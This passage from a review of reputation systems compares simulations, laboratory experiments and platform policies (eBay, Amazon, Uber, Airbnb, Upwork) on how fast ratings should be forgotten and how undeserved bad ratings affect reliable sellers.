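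Fan and colleagues then simulated sellers whose goods vary in value, since a seller can build a reputation on cheap items and cheat on an expensive one. An exponentially weighted score with two levels of smoothing gave these sellers a lasting reason to be honest. But the analysis assumes that buyers always rate correctly, so it doesn't cover sellers who get a bad rating by mistake.

### Shorter memory in a market with scammers

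Kolonin and colleagues varied memory directly. They simulated 1,000 agents for six months, and a fifth of the agents were scammers who bought from one another and left top ratings. The weight that the system gave a supplier's old score at each update worked as a forgetting factor. These are the results for a market of middling health, where an honest agent's average purchase was worth 20 times a scammer's:

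| Weight of the old score | Average score of honest agents | Average score of scammers | Honest buyers' spending lost to scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.4% |

With the longest memory, buyers lost as much as they did with no reputation system. The shortest memory cut the loss by more than half, but it lowered honest agents' scores as much as scammers'.

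The honest suppliers probably lost points because they sold little. Mistaken ratings cannot explain the loss, since honest buyers in the simulation never gave an honest supplier the lowest rating and scammers never rated honest suppliers. The system measures each period's results against those of the most successful agent, and it pulls the score of anyone without new ratings towards zero. A short memory makes both effects stronger. When Kolonin and colleagues changed the value that idle agents drift towards from zero to 0.5, the honest agents' average rose from 0.78 to 0.92, but the scammers' average doubled from 0.16 to 0.32.

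*A Reputation System for Multi-Agent Marketplaces* (Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up, used more realistic buyers, who had shopping lists and differed in their loyalty to suppliers. Ratings of honest suppliers now varied at random around their true quality. With a starting score of 0.5, 86% of honest suppliers in the healthiest market scored above 40% with the shortest memory, and 97% did with either of the longer ones. In the least healthy market, the share was 48% with the shortest memory, 56% with the middle one and 49% with the longest.

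How buyers used the scores mattered more. When buyers in the healthiest market chose suppliers in proportion to their scores, 82% of honest suppliers stayed above 40%. When buyers picked at random among suppliers above a threshold, 62% did, and when buyers always took the top-rated supplier, only 32% did. Suppliers who sell nothing get no ratings, so concentrating sales on a few suppliers can make the others look bad. Nobody joined or left the market in these runs, but Kolonin and colleagues warn that always choosing the top-rated supplier can shut out newcomers.

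### Slower forgetting for participants with more trade

If forgetting harms honest participants who trade little, a system could forget more slowly once it has some evidence about them. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReputationChain*, tested such a rule for firms in a supply chain. Every firm starts at a neutral score of 0.5, and its score drifts back towards 0.5 between trades. After t days without a trade, the distance from 0.5 has shrunk by the factor

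e^(−γt/(1 + κV))

where V is the number of verified trades the firm has made. If κ is zero, every score decays at the same speed. With a higher κ, each verified trade slows the decay.

The simulation set the decay rate, γ, to 0.1 and κ, which controls how much trade volume slows decay, to 0.3. If a firm with ten verified trades and a score of 0.8 stopped getting orders, its score would fall below the trust threshold of 0.65 after seven days under fixed decay and after 28 days under the volume-dependent rule.

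Iftekhar and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 60 honest firms over 40 days. Twenty were newcomers that traded about once every three days. Honest trades failed 10% of the time, so firms sometimes got bad marks by chance. At the end, 36% of newcomers were wrongly below the threshold under fixed decay, compared with 17% under volume-dependent decay. Raising κ to 0.8 lowered the latter share only slightly, to 15%.

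Honest newcomers did better when the system discounted old feedback less. Under fixed decay, many of them fell below the threshold because their past successes lost weight before they could make another sale. This result depends on the neutral score being below the threshold.

Volume-dependent decay did not make it easier to recover from a low score. The measure of recovery effort was about 1.3 under both rules, and the formula for updating scores may explain this. The latest trade counts for 35% of the new score, so one failure of average risk lowers a near-perfect score of 0.9 to 0.62, and a single success then usually raises it above 0.65. Scores therefore depend mostly on the last few trades, whatever happens between them, which probably explains why the share of wrongly low scores stayed above 10%.

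### False ratings by groups

In the simulations so far, reliable sellers suffered from bad luck or low sales. Chard and colleagues also tested deliberate lies, using the Cairn score with its three-day half-life. Their agents call on one another for answers and rate the results. Honest agents always answer correctly and rate truthfully. The others include agents that sometimes fail, agents that always give wrong answers, slanderers who give every peer the lowest rating, cliques that praise their own members, and agents that start well and then turn bad.

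Cairn's scores were accurate in this network. For agents that failed some of the time, the final score differed from the true success rate by 0.017 on average over 100 runs. The system detected 95% of the agents that turned bad before the simulation ended, and the rest when the simulation ran longer.

This accuracy probably required frequent ratings, because Cairn pulls a score towards 0.5 when it has little recent evidence. With the simulation's settings, an agent that never fails and receives one rating a day would score only about 0.67. An agent used once a month would have almost the same score as one that nobody had ever rated.

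As the first section described, Cairn caught few liars when agents refused to use peers below a cut-off. The cut-off required a score of at least 0.5 and a confidence level of at least 0.2, where confidence measures the amount of recent evidence. Under that rule, detection had an F1 score of only 0.07, where 1 means the system caught every liar and made no false accusations. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose peers at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores.

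The strict rule would also exclude honest agents for being idle. An agent with a perfect record and one rating a day would fall below the confidence limit after about six days without a rating. Forgetting would not help an agent with an undeserved low score either. As its old ratings lose weight, its score rises towards 0.5 without reaching it, and its confidence level falls towards zero.

While slanderers were a minority, the system almost never labeled an honest agent dishonest. As their number approached that of the honest raters, the error rate rose suddenly, and the system mislabeled nearly all honest agents. If everyone rates equally often, an honest agent's average rating equals the share of honest raters, which drops below one half when slanderers outnumber honest raters.

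Forgetting old ratings does not protect against continuing slander, because the slanderers keep adding new ones. It can also make a minority of slanderers more dangerous, because the score then depends mostly on a few recent ratings. With one rating a day and a three-day half-life, a score is about as noisy as an average of nine ratings. If 40% of raters are slanderers, at least five of nine ratings will be false 27% of the time. Among 101 ratings, the chance of a false majority is about 2%. Chard and colleagues did not vary the half-life, so their results do not show how much Cairn's resistance to slander depends on it.

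Forgetting old ratings is more useful against a short attack. Ten days after the slanderers stop, their ratings have only a tenth of their original weight, and an honest agent who still gets requests will soon regain a good score.

Groups can also coordinate false praise. Iftekhar and colleagues give less weight to a firm's successful trades when it deals repeatedly with the same few partners. In their simulation, colluding firms raised their scores by 0.14 under the full system, compared with 0.37 under a plain average, but 73% of the colluders still finished above the trust threshold. The rule never discounts failures, so an honest supplier with one loyal customer gets less credit for successful trades while still being fully penalized for failed ones. This discount lowered honest firms' average score from 0.78 to 0.76.

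### Time decay against other systems

Yamamoto and Hayashi (2025), in *Designing Reputation Systems for Manufacturing Data Trading Markets*, compared a time-decaying average (half-life 25) with four other scores. They simulated 2,000 sellers and 2,000 buyers of industrial data over ten years in monthly steps. Sellers learned by trial and error whether to compete on price, quality or trust. Buyers weighed quality, price and the seller's score.

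One of the four rival methods was a beta score with no time decay. Two others, PageRank and PowerTrust, gave more weight to some participants' ratings than to others'. The fourth, PeerTrust, combined time decay with the reviewer's record and the quality of the data sold.

The market earned the most under PageRank, but a few sellers took much of the trade and average quality was lowest. Time decay, the beta score and PeerTrust all kept quality steady and prices fairly well matched to quality. The beta score forgets nothing and did about as well as time decay, so the comparison gives little reason to credit forgetting for these results.

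Yamamoto and Hayashi's study also provides little evidence about mistaken ratings. They made each review depend partly on the seller's existing score, so a seller with a low score would tend to get worse reviews for the same data. A false low rating could therefore keep leading to new bad ratings after its own weight had faded. But they did not test this, vary the half-life, or check how sensitive their results were to the other settings.

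### Recent track records and the gain from cheating

Gatta and colleagues numerically solved a model of a single AI agent instead of simulating a whole market. The agent's business depends on its score and its track record, in which recent activity counts most. In each period, it can earn an honest fee or steal part of the money customers have entrusted to it, and then start again under a new identity.

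In Gatta and colleagues' main example, the agent earns a 6% fee on the money it handles and can steal 70% of it. If the agent values each period 10% less than the one before, an extra dollar of business per period is worth 60 cents in honest fees over its lifetime, but 70 cents if it steals, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting. If the agent values each period only 5% less, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes it more careful. This pattern holds when the record changes slowly. But when they gave new information a weight of 10% or 20%, a better reputation increased the temptation in some situations and reduced it in others.

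Faster forgetting also makes it quicker to start over under a new identity, which begins with 1% of a full track record. By the model's formula, building half of a full record takes about 23 periods when each period has a weight of 10%, but more than 2,000 when the weight is 0.1%. The faster rule helps honest newcomers as much as returning cheats.

Gatta and colleagues give each new agent a 1% starting record, because an agent with no record would get no business and so could never build one. Ratings in their model follow exactly from the quality of the work, so an honest agent never gets a bad rating by chance.

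### A stronger prior instead of a shorter memory

A platform can also reduce the effect of an early bad rating without deleting any feedback, by giving more weight to the prior. The seller's score then starts near the market average and moves away from it slowly.

Ma and colleagues tested this with 25 products whose quality they took from viewing data on a video platform. Five products were on sale at a time. Each buyer randomly guessed each product's quality, within the range that its ratings made plausible, and bought the product with the highest guess. Products had a 1% chance of leaving after each purchase, whatever their ratings.

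Compared with a plain average, a weak prior reduced the differences in sales between equally good products by 30% and matched buyers to good products only 10% less efficiently. With the strongest prior, early luck no longer mattered, but ratings hardly mattered either, and buyers lost almost three times as much by missing the best product on sale. A strong prior also underrates the best products and overrates the worst, so no single strength suits every seller.

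If Bob were new, a prior could affect whether he stays above the 95% threshold from the arithmetic section. If the platform starts every seller at 96% and gives this prior the weight of 100 ratings, a seller rated by lifetime average can receive exactly one more bad rating than without the prior and still not fall below 95%. The table shows how many sellers fall below 95% at some point in their first 19 sales.

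| | No prior | Prior of 96% with the weight of 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sellers (2% bad ratings) | 32% | 5% |
| Poor sellers (10% bad ratings) | 86% | 58% |

No forgetting rule could do what the prior does, but the prior also lets more poor sellers get through their first sales unnoticed. As ratings accumulate, the prior has less influence and the poor sellers' scores fall.

This correction fails if the platform combines a strong prior with fast forgetting. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a seller's own ratings never carry more total weight than ten new ratings, while the prior carries the weight of 100. A typical poor seller would then score about 95.5% indefinitely.

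A strong prior helps only if it is above the threshold. If the average seller gets 6% bad ratings, an accurate prior would be 94%, and even a reliable newcomer would need many good ratings to reach 95%. Prior weighting also doesn't specifically help sellers who have improved, because their old bad ratings keep their full weight. It therefore works better against early false ratings than against outdated ones.

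### When a low score stops sales

None of these studies does all four things needed to test whether forgetting keeps reliable sellers in the market: vary how quickly old ratings lose weight, include some undeserved bad ratings, let low scores reduce sales, and let sellers without sales go out of business.

| Study | What varied | How the score affected sales | Bad ratings of reliable sellers | Exit |
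|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Total, average or smoothed score | Lower bids | None in the analysis | Only to change identity |
| Kolonin and colleagues | Weight of the old score | Three rules for choosing suppliers | Random variation in ratings | None |
| Iftekhar and colleagues | Fixed or volume-dependent decay | No effect | Real failures in 10% of trades | None |
| Chard and colleagues | Routing rule and number of liars | Three routing rules | Lies by other agents | None |
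| Yamamoto and Hayashi | Type of score | One factor among several | No separate errors | None |
| Gatta and colleagues | Speed of updating | Less business | None | Only to restart |
| Ma and colleagues | Strength of the prior | Fewer sales | Chance | Random |

Iftekhar and colleagues let firms trade at the same rate whatever their scores, and this assumption can greatly affect the results. If trading partners instead refused every firm below 0.65, no newcomer could make a first sale, because newcomers start at 0.5. Almost any failure would push an established honest firm below the threshold, and this would happen after about ten trades on average. The firm would never return, because scores drift towards 0.5. The decay rule would eventually shut out nearly every honest firm, whereas it left 17% of newcomers with wrongly low scores when all firms kept trading.

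These simulations are therefore better evidence about the accuracy of scores than about which sellers stay in the market. They give good reason to think that fast forgetting harms reliable participants who trade rarely, since this happened in two quite different designs. They also support sending some buyers to sellers with low scores. But none of the simulations included sellers' rent or savings, so they cannot show how long a real seller could wait for those buyers.

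## Laboratory markets

Laboratory experiments can show how people react to ratings, because the experimenters know what each seller actually delivered. Unlike simulated buyers, who follow fixed rules, real buyers may misread a rating, forgive a bad one or leave none at all.

### Every rating or only the latest

The most direct test of memory length is an experiment in *Trust in Markets* (Mans, 2015), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Cologne. Mans and three co-authors had 60 people buy from computerised sellers for 60 rounds. Half of the buyers saw every rating a seller had received, and the other half saw only the latest one.

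Each group had six buyers and six sellers, three good and three bad. Good sellers delivered high quality (50 or more on a scale from 0 to 100) 75% of the time, and bad sellers 25% of the time. In each round a buyer met one seller, saw the ratings and named the most they would pay. If this was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, the buyer bought the item at the drawn price and then had to rate the seller from 0 to 100.

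The experimenters added no errors to the ratings. But a quarter of a good seller's deliveries turned out badly by chance, so good sellers regularly received bad ratings.

In theory, the latest rating could contain as much information as the whole record. Let R be the previous buyer's estimate of the chance that the seller is good. After a high-quality delivery, the next buyer would post

0.75 × R / (0.75 × R + 0.25 × (1 − R))

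and after a low-quality one would swap the 0.75 and the 0.25. Starting from 50%, one high-quality delivery gives a rating of 75% and a second gives 90%. If everyone rated this way, hiding the older ratings would lose nothing.

When only the latest rating was visible, just 2% of ratings matched the formula exactly and only 16% came within five points of it. Many buyers reported the quality they had just received, so the next buyer learned nothing about earlier sales.

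| | All ratings visible | Only the latest visible |
|---|---|---|
| Good sellers' chance of a sale in each round | 66% | 52% |
| Bad sellers' chance of a sale in each round | 41% | 44% |
| Quality buyers expected from good sellers (true average 62) | 63 | 51 |
| Quality buyers expected from bad sellers (true average 37) | 39 | 42 |
| Buyers' profit per round | 29.0 | 26.0 |

The short memory cost good sellers about a fifth of their sales. The small gain for bad sellers could be chance.

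Mans does not report how quickly good sellers recovered from a bad rating, but his regression allows an estimate. When buyers saw only the latest rating, a seller rated 75 had about a 55% chance of a sale, and a seller rated 25 had about 39%. At the lower rate, a good seller would need 3.4 rounds on average to make a high-quality sale and replace the bad rating. This is quick, but one sale in four would bring another bad rating. Bad ratings would also stay visible longer than good ones because they slow sales, a mild form of the hot stove effect. A good seller would therefore show a bad rating about 32% of the time, although only 25% of their deliveries were poor.

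With a full record, bad luck did sellers almost no harm. If a seller has eight high-quality and four low-quality deliveries on record, a buyer who reasons correctly is 98.8% sure that the seller is good. One more poor delivery lowers that to 96.4%. Expected quality falls by 0.6 points, compared with 16 points when a lone rating drops from 75 to 25.

These results support the idea that a long record protects a seller like Bob. But the comparison is extreme, and the sellers never changed, so old ratings never became outdated. The way buyers rated also caused part of the problem. Mans suggests that a platform could ask buyers to report only the quality they received and calculate the updated estimate itself, much as the beta score without forgetting does.

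Mans also describes two exploratory sessions with 64 people, half of them sellers who chose and paid for the quality of their items. Average quality was 82 when buyers saw all ratings and 68 when they saw only the latest, and the share of items sold fell from 52% to 41%. In Dellarocas's model, the latest rating alone deters cheating as well as a longer record does. It did not here, perhaps because prices were random, so a bad rating could lose a seller the next sale but not lower its price. The result is tentative because there were only four groups under each rule.

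### When sellers can erase their own record

On many platforms, a seller can leave a bad record behind by opening a new account. In *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, Wibral (2014) tested how this affects a market, in an experiment with 288 students.

In each of 20 rounds, a buyer received 10 units of money and could send any amount to a seller. The experimenter tripled what was sent, and the seller decided how much to return. The amount sent measures the buyer's trust, and the buyer's percentage profit measures the seller's trustworthiness. Buyers then rated the seller as good, neutral or bad. Some participants joined partway through. In one version, sellers could erase their profile free of charge before any round and appear as new.

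| | Average amount sent | Buyers' average profit |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 5.2 | 16% |
| Ratings that sellers can erase | 6.0 | 36% |
| Permanent ratings | 7.0 | 61% |

With eight sessions of each kind, the difference between erasable and permanent ratings is borderline statistically significant. The effect on newcomers is clearer. Buyers sent 7.4 units to a new seller when records were permanent and 4.9 when sellers could erase them. In a simpler version with 96 participants, buyers could only buy or refuse. They bought from new sellers 96% of the time when records were permanent and 52% of the time when they were erasable.

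Buyers had good reason to be wary of sellers labelled new, because only 10% of those sellers had really just arrived. Buyers made an average profit of 40% with the true newcomers and a loss of 10% with sellers who had erased a profile.

Erasure could help a reliable seller whose first rating was a mistake. Buyers sent 3.3 units to sellers with one more bad rating than good, so starting again as new was worth about 1.6 units in the next round. But honest newcomers lost about 2.5 units each because other sellers could erase their profiles and appear new. Cheats gained most from erasure. Sellers who collected mostly bad ratings earned 20.7 units a round when profiles could be erased, while those who collected mostly good ones earned 18.4. Under permanent records, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly.

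Deleting everyone's ratings on the same schedule should do less damage than letting sellers erase their own profiles. A cheat loses sales while waiting for the bad rating to expire, and because good sellers' old ratings expire too, an empty record is weaker evidence of a bad past. In Wibral's market, 86% of sellers with one more bad rating than good erased their profiles, which made a blank record a bad sign. The experiment is therefore good evidence against free new accounts but weak evidence against deleting everyone's ratings after a year. The two policies interact, though, because a seller who can open a new account today doesn't need to wait for expiry.

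When profiles could be erased, buyers would have done best to send new sellers nothing, but they sent nearly half their money. One explanation Wibral offers is that people have "preferences for appropriate choices", an idea from Grosskopf and Sarin's experiment *Is Reputation Good or Bad?* (2010). Sellers seem to have such preferences too. In the last round, when a reputation no longer had any value, 11 of the 34 sellers who received money still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%. Such preferences matter in the mechanic game because the market survives if enough mechanics refuse on principle to do a harmful repair. But Wibral's sellers never had to choose between their record and a customer's interest, so their behaviour is only weak evidence that mechanics would refuse.

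### Missing and one-sided ratings

Many buyers never leave a rating, which slows a good seller's recovery. In an experiment with 152 participants, the system had a 20%, 40% or 60% chance of recording a seller's conduct, and its records contained no errors. Buyers saw only the latest recorded decision. At the normal price, they bought 89% of the time when the latest record was good, 22% when it was bad and 61% when there was none.

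If these rates hold whatever the chance of recording, a seller who has a bad record but now behaves honestly would need about 22 rounds on average to replace it when the system records 20% of sales, and about seven when it records 60%. The whole session lasted only 24 rounds.

Sellers could recover faster by offering a discount that gave away their entire profit on the sale. Buyers then bought from sellers with bad records 86% of the time, which would shorten the expected recovery to about six rounds at the lowest recording rate and two at the highest. In a second experiment, with 150 participants, buyers could choose between two sellers, and the share of offers with a discount rose from 9% to 30%. The recording rate did not significantly change how often sellers offered discounts in either experiment. A reliable seller may be able to recover without any forgetting, but only if they can afford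 to forgo their profit for a while.

Keser and Späth (2020), in *The Value of Bad Ratings*, had 300 people play the same trust game as Wibral's participants, but restricted the ratings that buyers could give. Buyers sent 7.0 units on average when they could rate sellers positively or negatively, 7.1 when they could give only negative ratings, and 6.1 when they could give only positive ones. The average fell only when buyers could not give negative ratings, which fits Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's advice to keep bad records for longer, although the experiment did not delete any ratings.

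However, a system with only negative ratings is harder on individual sellers. When buyers could give only negative ratings, their odds of giving one were more than five times as high, for the same return on their money, as when they could also give positive ratings. Keser and Späth also point out that a seller has little chance to repair the score after a negative rating.

Their data show that a bad rating has less effect as a permanent record grows. Sellers with ten percentage points more negative ratings received about 0.8 units less from the next buyer. One bad rating in five rounds would therefore reduce what a seller receives in the next round by about 1.6 units, and one in 19 rounds by about 0.4. The estimate comes mostly from ratings that sellers deserved, but buyers could not tell those from undeserved ones.

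### When ratings are wrong

Buyers may prevent some false ratings. In another experiment in Mans's dissertation, half of the auctions included a chance event that raised or lowered the quality sellers had shipped, so a disappointed buyer couldn't be sure that the seller was at fault. Buyers then rated disappointing items more leniently, and they were less likely to leave a rating when quality differed from what the seller had announced. Alice might have done the same if she had suspected the courier. But sellers took advantage of this leniency by deceiving buyers more, and buyers bore the whole loss.

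Louis, Markopoulos and colleagues, in *Market Performance and Review System Informativeness*, come closest to testing false negative ratings. They ran 24 markets, each with three buyers and three sellers, for 90 rounds. Sellers chose a price and either high or low quality. Buyers saw the prices and one good or bad review of each seller, which depended on the quality the seller chose in the previous round and disappeared after one round. Buyers could also buy a high-quality item elsewhere at a fixed, higher price.

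The computer wrote the reviews and made mistakes at a known rate, which differed between treatments for the first 45 rounds. Every market had the accurate system for the last 45 rounds.

| Reviews in the first half | High quality gets a bad review | Low quality gets a good review | Buyers' purchases from the market's sellers, first half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7% | 7% | 83% | 81% |
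| Many false bad reviews | 65% | 3% | 61% | 79% |
| Many false good reviews | 3% | 65% | 65% | 46% |
| Many of both | 40% | 40% | 54% | 76% |

False bad reviews hurt good sellers. The published totals imply that when such reviews were common, a seller with a bad review sold about 0.4 items a round and one with a good review sold about 1.25. A seller who always chose high quality would have sold about 0.7 items a round, compared with 0.93 under accurate reviews. Differences in price may explain part of this gap.

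Buyers made some allowance for the errors. In these markets, they made about half of their purchases from sellers with bad reviews, compared with about a sixth when reviews were accurate. This was sensible, because two thirds of all offers were of high quality, and even a seller with a bad review had a 56% chance of having chosen high quality in the previous round.

Once the reviews became accurate, trade recovered almost completely in the markets that had suffered from false bad reviews, but it did not recover in those that had had false good reviews. Buyers there continued to avoid the sellers, although 77% of offers were now of high quality. Sellers' average profit fell from 3.0 to 1.7 points a round, so reliable sellers were harmed by the false praise others had received. Forgetting bad ratings also makes some poor sellers look good, so a platform that forgets them too readily could lose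 buyers' trust and find it hard to regain. This evidence is tentative, though, because each treatment had only six markets.

### Sellers who cannot go out of business

None of these experiments let a seller fail, so they can measure lost sales but not exit from the market. Sessions lasted between one and two hours, sellers paid no rent, and nobody could leave for a better job. In the trust games, a seller whom every buyer avoided still received 10 units a round. A real shop whose fixed costs take up four fifths of its gross profit would lose money if its sales fell as much as they did in Mans's memory experiment.

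Lock-out was also nearly impossible in these experiments. In Mans's, every seller met a buyer in every round, whatever the seller's rating, and the random price was sometimes low enough that even a doubtful buyer would buy. In Louis and colleagues', sellers received a new review every round even if they had sold nothing. On a large platform, by contrast, buyers can choose among hundreds of sellers and may never look at one with a poor score.

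Only Mans varied the length of memory, comparing a single rating with the complete record. The experiments therefore do not show whether buyers would treat good sellers better with a window of 20 ratings or 100, or with a score that fades over calendar time. They also do not show how forgetting affects sellers who have improved for reasons outside their control, such as a change of supplier, because the only experiment that compared memory lengths for different types of seller kept each seller's type fixed.

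## What marketplaces forget, and when they expel

In the laboratory, buyers saw either every rating or only the latest. Large platforms mostly choose something in between. eBay, Amazon, Uber, Airbnb and the freelance marketplace Upwork all use rolling windows to judge their sellers, and none uses a forgetting factor for this. Amazon comes closest in its star ratings for products, where it gives newer reviews more weight because products may improve or get worse.

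### The windows

Uber is the only one of the five marketplaces that drops old ratings by count. Under its *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (February 2026), a US driver's rating is the average of the last 500 ratings from riders. The other four use calendar time, according to eBay's *Seller standards policy*, Amazon's *Order defect rate*, Airbnb's *What's required to be a Superhost* and Upwork's help pages, all undated.

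| Measure | What counts | When an entry drops out | What a poor result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay seller level (UK) | Orders the seller cancelled and complaints the seller failed to resolve | After 3 months for sellers with more than 400 recent sales, otherwise after 12 | Higher fees and limits on selling if defects exceed 2% of sales, or if unresolved complaints exceed both two and 0.3% of sales |
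| Amazon order defect rate | Ratings of one or two stars, upheld claims and card chargebacks | After 60 days | Possible suspension of offers above 1% |
| Uber driver rating | Riders' ratings | After 500 more ratings | Loss of access below a minimum that varies by city |
| Upwork Job Success Score | Outcomes of contracts | After 6, 12 or 24 months, whichever gives the best score | Difficulty finding work below 79% |
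| Airbnb Superhost status | Guests' ratings, among other things | After 12 months, with a check every quarter | Loss of the Superhost badge below 4.8 stars |

All five measures drop good and bad entries at the same age, so none of these platforms follows Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's advice to keep bad records longer.

eBay also shows buyers the percentage of a seller's ratings that are positive. According to Auction Nudge's *An Absolute Beginner's Guide to the eBay Feedback System*, a negative rating counts towards this percentage for 12 months but stays on the seller's record afterwards. A buyer who reads back far enough can still find it, so by the logic of *Memory and Markets* the twelve-month percentage may do less for a seller with a bad past than deletion would.

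eBay's *Updates to Feedback* (2025) confirms that feedback has no effect on a seller's level. The level depends on cancelled orders and on complaints that eBay reviewed and decided against the seller. A buyer's mistaken rating can therefore drive customers away, but it cannot by itself get the seller restricted.

Airbnb does not publish the score at which it removes a host. Its *Ground rules for home hosts* tells hosts to avoid "too many low ratings" and warns that repeated or severe violations can lead to suspension or removal. So a host with a few bad reviews can't work out how close they are to removal or how long they must wait to be safe.

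### What one bad rating does

One undeserved rating hardly affects an established Uber driver. One star instead of five lowers the average of the last 500 ratings by 0.008 stars. The rating drops out after 500 more rated trips, which takes ten weeks at 50 a week and almost two years at five a week. Uber's Colorado policy does not list the minimum average for each city, but *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (Garg and Johari, 2019) cites a 2015 report that an average of 4.6 put drivers at risk. A driver whose other ratings average 4.9 would need 39 one-star ratings among the last 500 to fall below 4.6.

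New drivers have much less protection. A one-star rating and eight five-star ratings average 4.56. Uber tells drivers in *How star ratings work* to expect their average to vary over the first 50 to 100 trips. A driver who loses access gets no new ratings, so old ratings stop dropping out of the window. Uber offers a course, after which some drivers may be able to give rides again.

Amazon's much shorter window is harder on small sellers. A seller's order defect rate must stay under 1%, so one bad rating breaches the limit for anyone with fewer than 100 orders in 60 days. In *Order Defect Rate/Negative Feedback* (2024), a discussion on Amazon's seller forum, someone who had been selling for more than six years described how one negative rating in March 2024 raised their defect rate to 1.12%, or one order in 89. Amazon then stopped featuring the seller's offers in the position on the product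 page that brings in most sales. By mid-May the rate had nearly doubled to 2.13%, or one order in 47, without a new complaint, because the seller's orders had fallen.

This lock-out need not be permanent, because ratings leave the window as time passes. An Amazon moderator confirmed in the thread that the rating should drop out after 60 days. Another seller had noticed that the reporting period ended about two weeks before the current date, so the real wait would be closer to 75 days. The moderator also warned that Amazon could not guarantee that the featured offers would return. The thread does not make clear whether the original rating was deserved, and one forum complaint cannot show how common such cases are.

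The short window later solved the seller's problem, but it had also helped cause it. At the same pace of sales, the seller would have had about 540 orders in a year, and one defect would have been less than 0.2% of them. Suppose a reliable seller gets an undeserved defect on 0.5% of orders and has 50 orders every 60 days, regardless of its defect rate. Its measured defect rate would be at or above 1% about 22% of the time with Amazon's window, but only 7% of the time with a twelve-month one. For a seller with 1,000 orders every 60 days, this would happen only 3% of the time even with the short window.

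eBay deals with this by using a longer window for smaller sellers and by ignoring small numbers of defects. Two unresolved complaints are always allowed, and a defect rate above 2% counts only if the defects involve more than four different buyers. In one of eBay's own examples, a fabric shop cancels 25 of its 1,000 orders because a bolt of cloth is damaged. Only two buyers had placed those orders, so the shop keeps its standing. A bike-parts seller who cancels the same number of orders from 25 buyers does not.

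Upwork's rule is the most forgiving of the five. Upwork subtracts negative outcomes from successful ones and divides by the total, so one bad contract in place of a good one costs a freelancer twice as much as it would in a simple percentage. But it makes this calculation for the past 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the highest result. Take a freelancer who completes ten contracts every six months, all of equal weight, and gets one bad outcome after a perfect record:

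| Score | Immediately after the bad outcome | Time until it returns to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months only | 80% | 6 months |
| 12 months only | 90% | 12 months |
| 24 months only | 95% | 24 months |
| Best of the three | 95% | 6 months |

Changing the length of a single window doesn't change the total loss, but showing the best of several windows reduces it, because the long window keeps the drop small and the short one ends it early.

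The rule also helps unreliable freelancers. If four of the freelancer's last ten contracts had gone badly, the six-month score would be 20%, but clients would see 80%. The rule helps less when a freelancer stops getting work, because there are no recent good contracts to fill the six-month window and the bad one presumably keeps counting in the longer windows. Upwork drops a contract from the score once its last payment is more than 24 months old. Larger jobs carry more weight, so a mistaken verdict on a freelancer's biggest contract would do more harm than the table shows.

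### Why rating inflation leaves so little room

On most of these platforms, nearly everyone has a high score. Garg and Johari collect evidence of this from earlier research. More than 90% of the eBay sellers in a study covering 2011 to 2014 had at least 98% positive ratings, and almost 95% of Airbnb hosts averaged between 4.5 and 5 stars. On oDesk, the freelance site that became Upwork, the average rating rose from below 4 stars to about 4.8 over nine years, a larger increase than better work could explain. Bob, with 90 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, would have ranked in the bottom tenth of those eBay sellers.

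This *rating inflation* forces a platform that wants to single out good or bad participants to set its thresholds close to the maximum. Airbnb's Superhost badge requires an average of 4.8. A host with one one-star rating needs at least 20 ratings in the year to keep the badge if all the others are five stars, and at least 39 if the others average 4.9. With 30 ratings, 29 of them averaging 4.9, the host would fall to 4.77. Airbnb checks the past 12 months every quarter, so the bad rating would count in four consecutive checks, and the host could lose the badge for about a year.

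The damage comes mainly from how close the typical score is to the threshold. Suppose instead that good hosts averaged 4.0 and the badge required 3.5. A one-star rating would lower the average of a host with 30 ratings from 4.0 to 3.9, almost as large a drop as before, but the host would lose the badge only after more than five such ratings.

Rating inflation also makes ratings less useful to buyers. If five stars can mean anything from adequate to superb, only the rare complaint distinguishes one seller from another, so negative ratings have an outsized influence, as Garg and Johari note. On eBay, more transactions led to a dispute than to negative feedback, which is a good reason for eBay to judge sellers by disputes instead.

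In a randomised trial on a large online labour market, Garg and Johari tested a way to spread ratings out. After a job ended, clients answered an extra question about the freelancer, and some chose from phrases such as "Best Freelancer I've Hired". While 80.6% of freelancers received the top star rating, fewer than 35.8% received the top phrase. The phrases were also more informative. Clients were up to 30.8% more likely to rehire a freelancer after giving the top answer on one of these scales than after giving the top number.

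Wording like this could let a platform set its threshold further below the maximum, so one mistaken rating would be less likely to exclude anyone. This benefit is plausible but untested, because the trial measured how well ratings reflect quality, not who loses work. It might also wear off. Ratings on the new question did not rise during the trial, but inflation on oDesk built up over years.

### Removing the error instead of waiting

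A platform can also delete a false rating as soon as someone shows that it is false. Under the Australian version of eBay's *Feedback policy* (2026), eBay removes negative feedback about delivery if tracking shows that the parcel arrived on time, so Bob would have a strong case. He can ask for this within 90 days of the sale, without waiting for Alice to discover that her mother signed for the parcel. If eBay agrees, the rating disappears within 24 hours.

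If Alice does discover it, she can correct the rating herself. eBay lets a seller ask a buyer to revise feedback that is less than 30 days old, and the buyer has ten days to respond (*Replying to feedback you received for an item you sold*). Sellers get five such requests a year, plus five for every 1,000 ratings they receive. A seller who receives 1,000 ratings a year, 1% of them negative, could therefore request a revision of all ten negative ratings.

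The other platforms exclude certain ratings too:

- Uber's *Understand and improve your driver rating* explains that ratings about matters outside the driver's control, such as pricing or faults in the app, do not count. Uber also excludes ratings from riders it considers overly negative or biased.
- Upwork ignores feedback from clients whom it has flagged for a history of poor collaboration.
- Amazon may strike through a comment that is entirely about a late or missing parcel if the seller shipped on time using Amazon's own postage service, according to the rule that a seller quotes in *Address Undeliverable Negative Feedback Strike-Through*.

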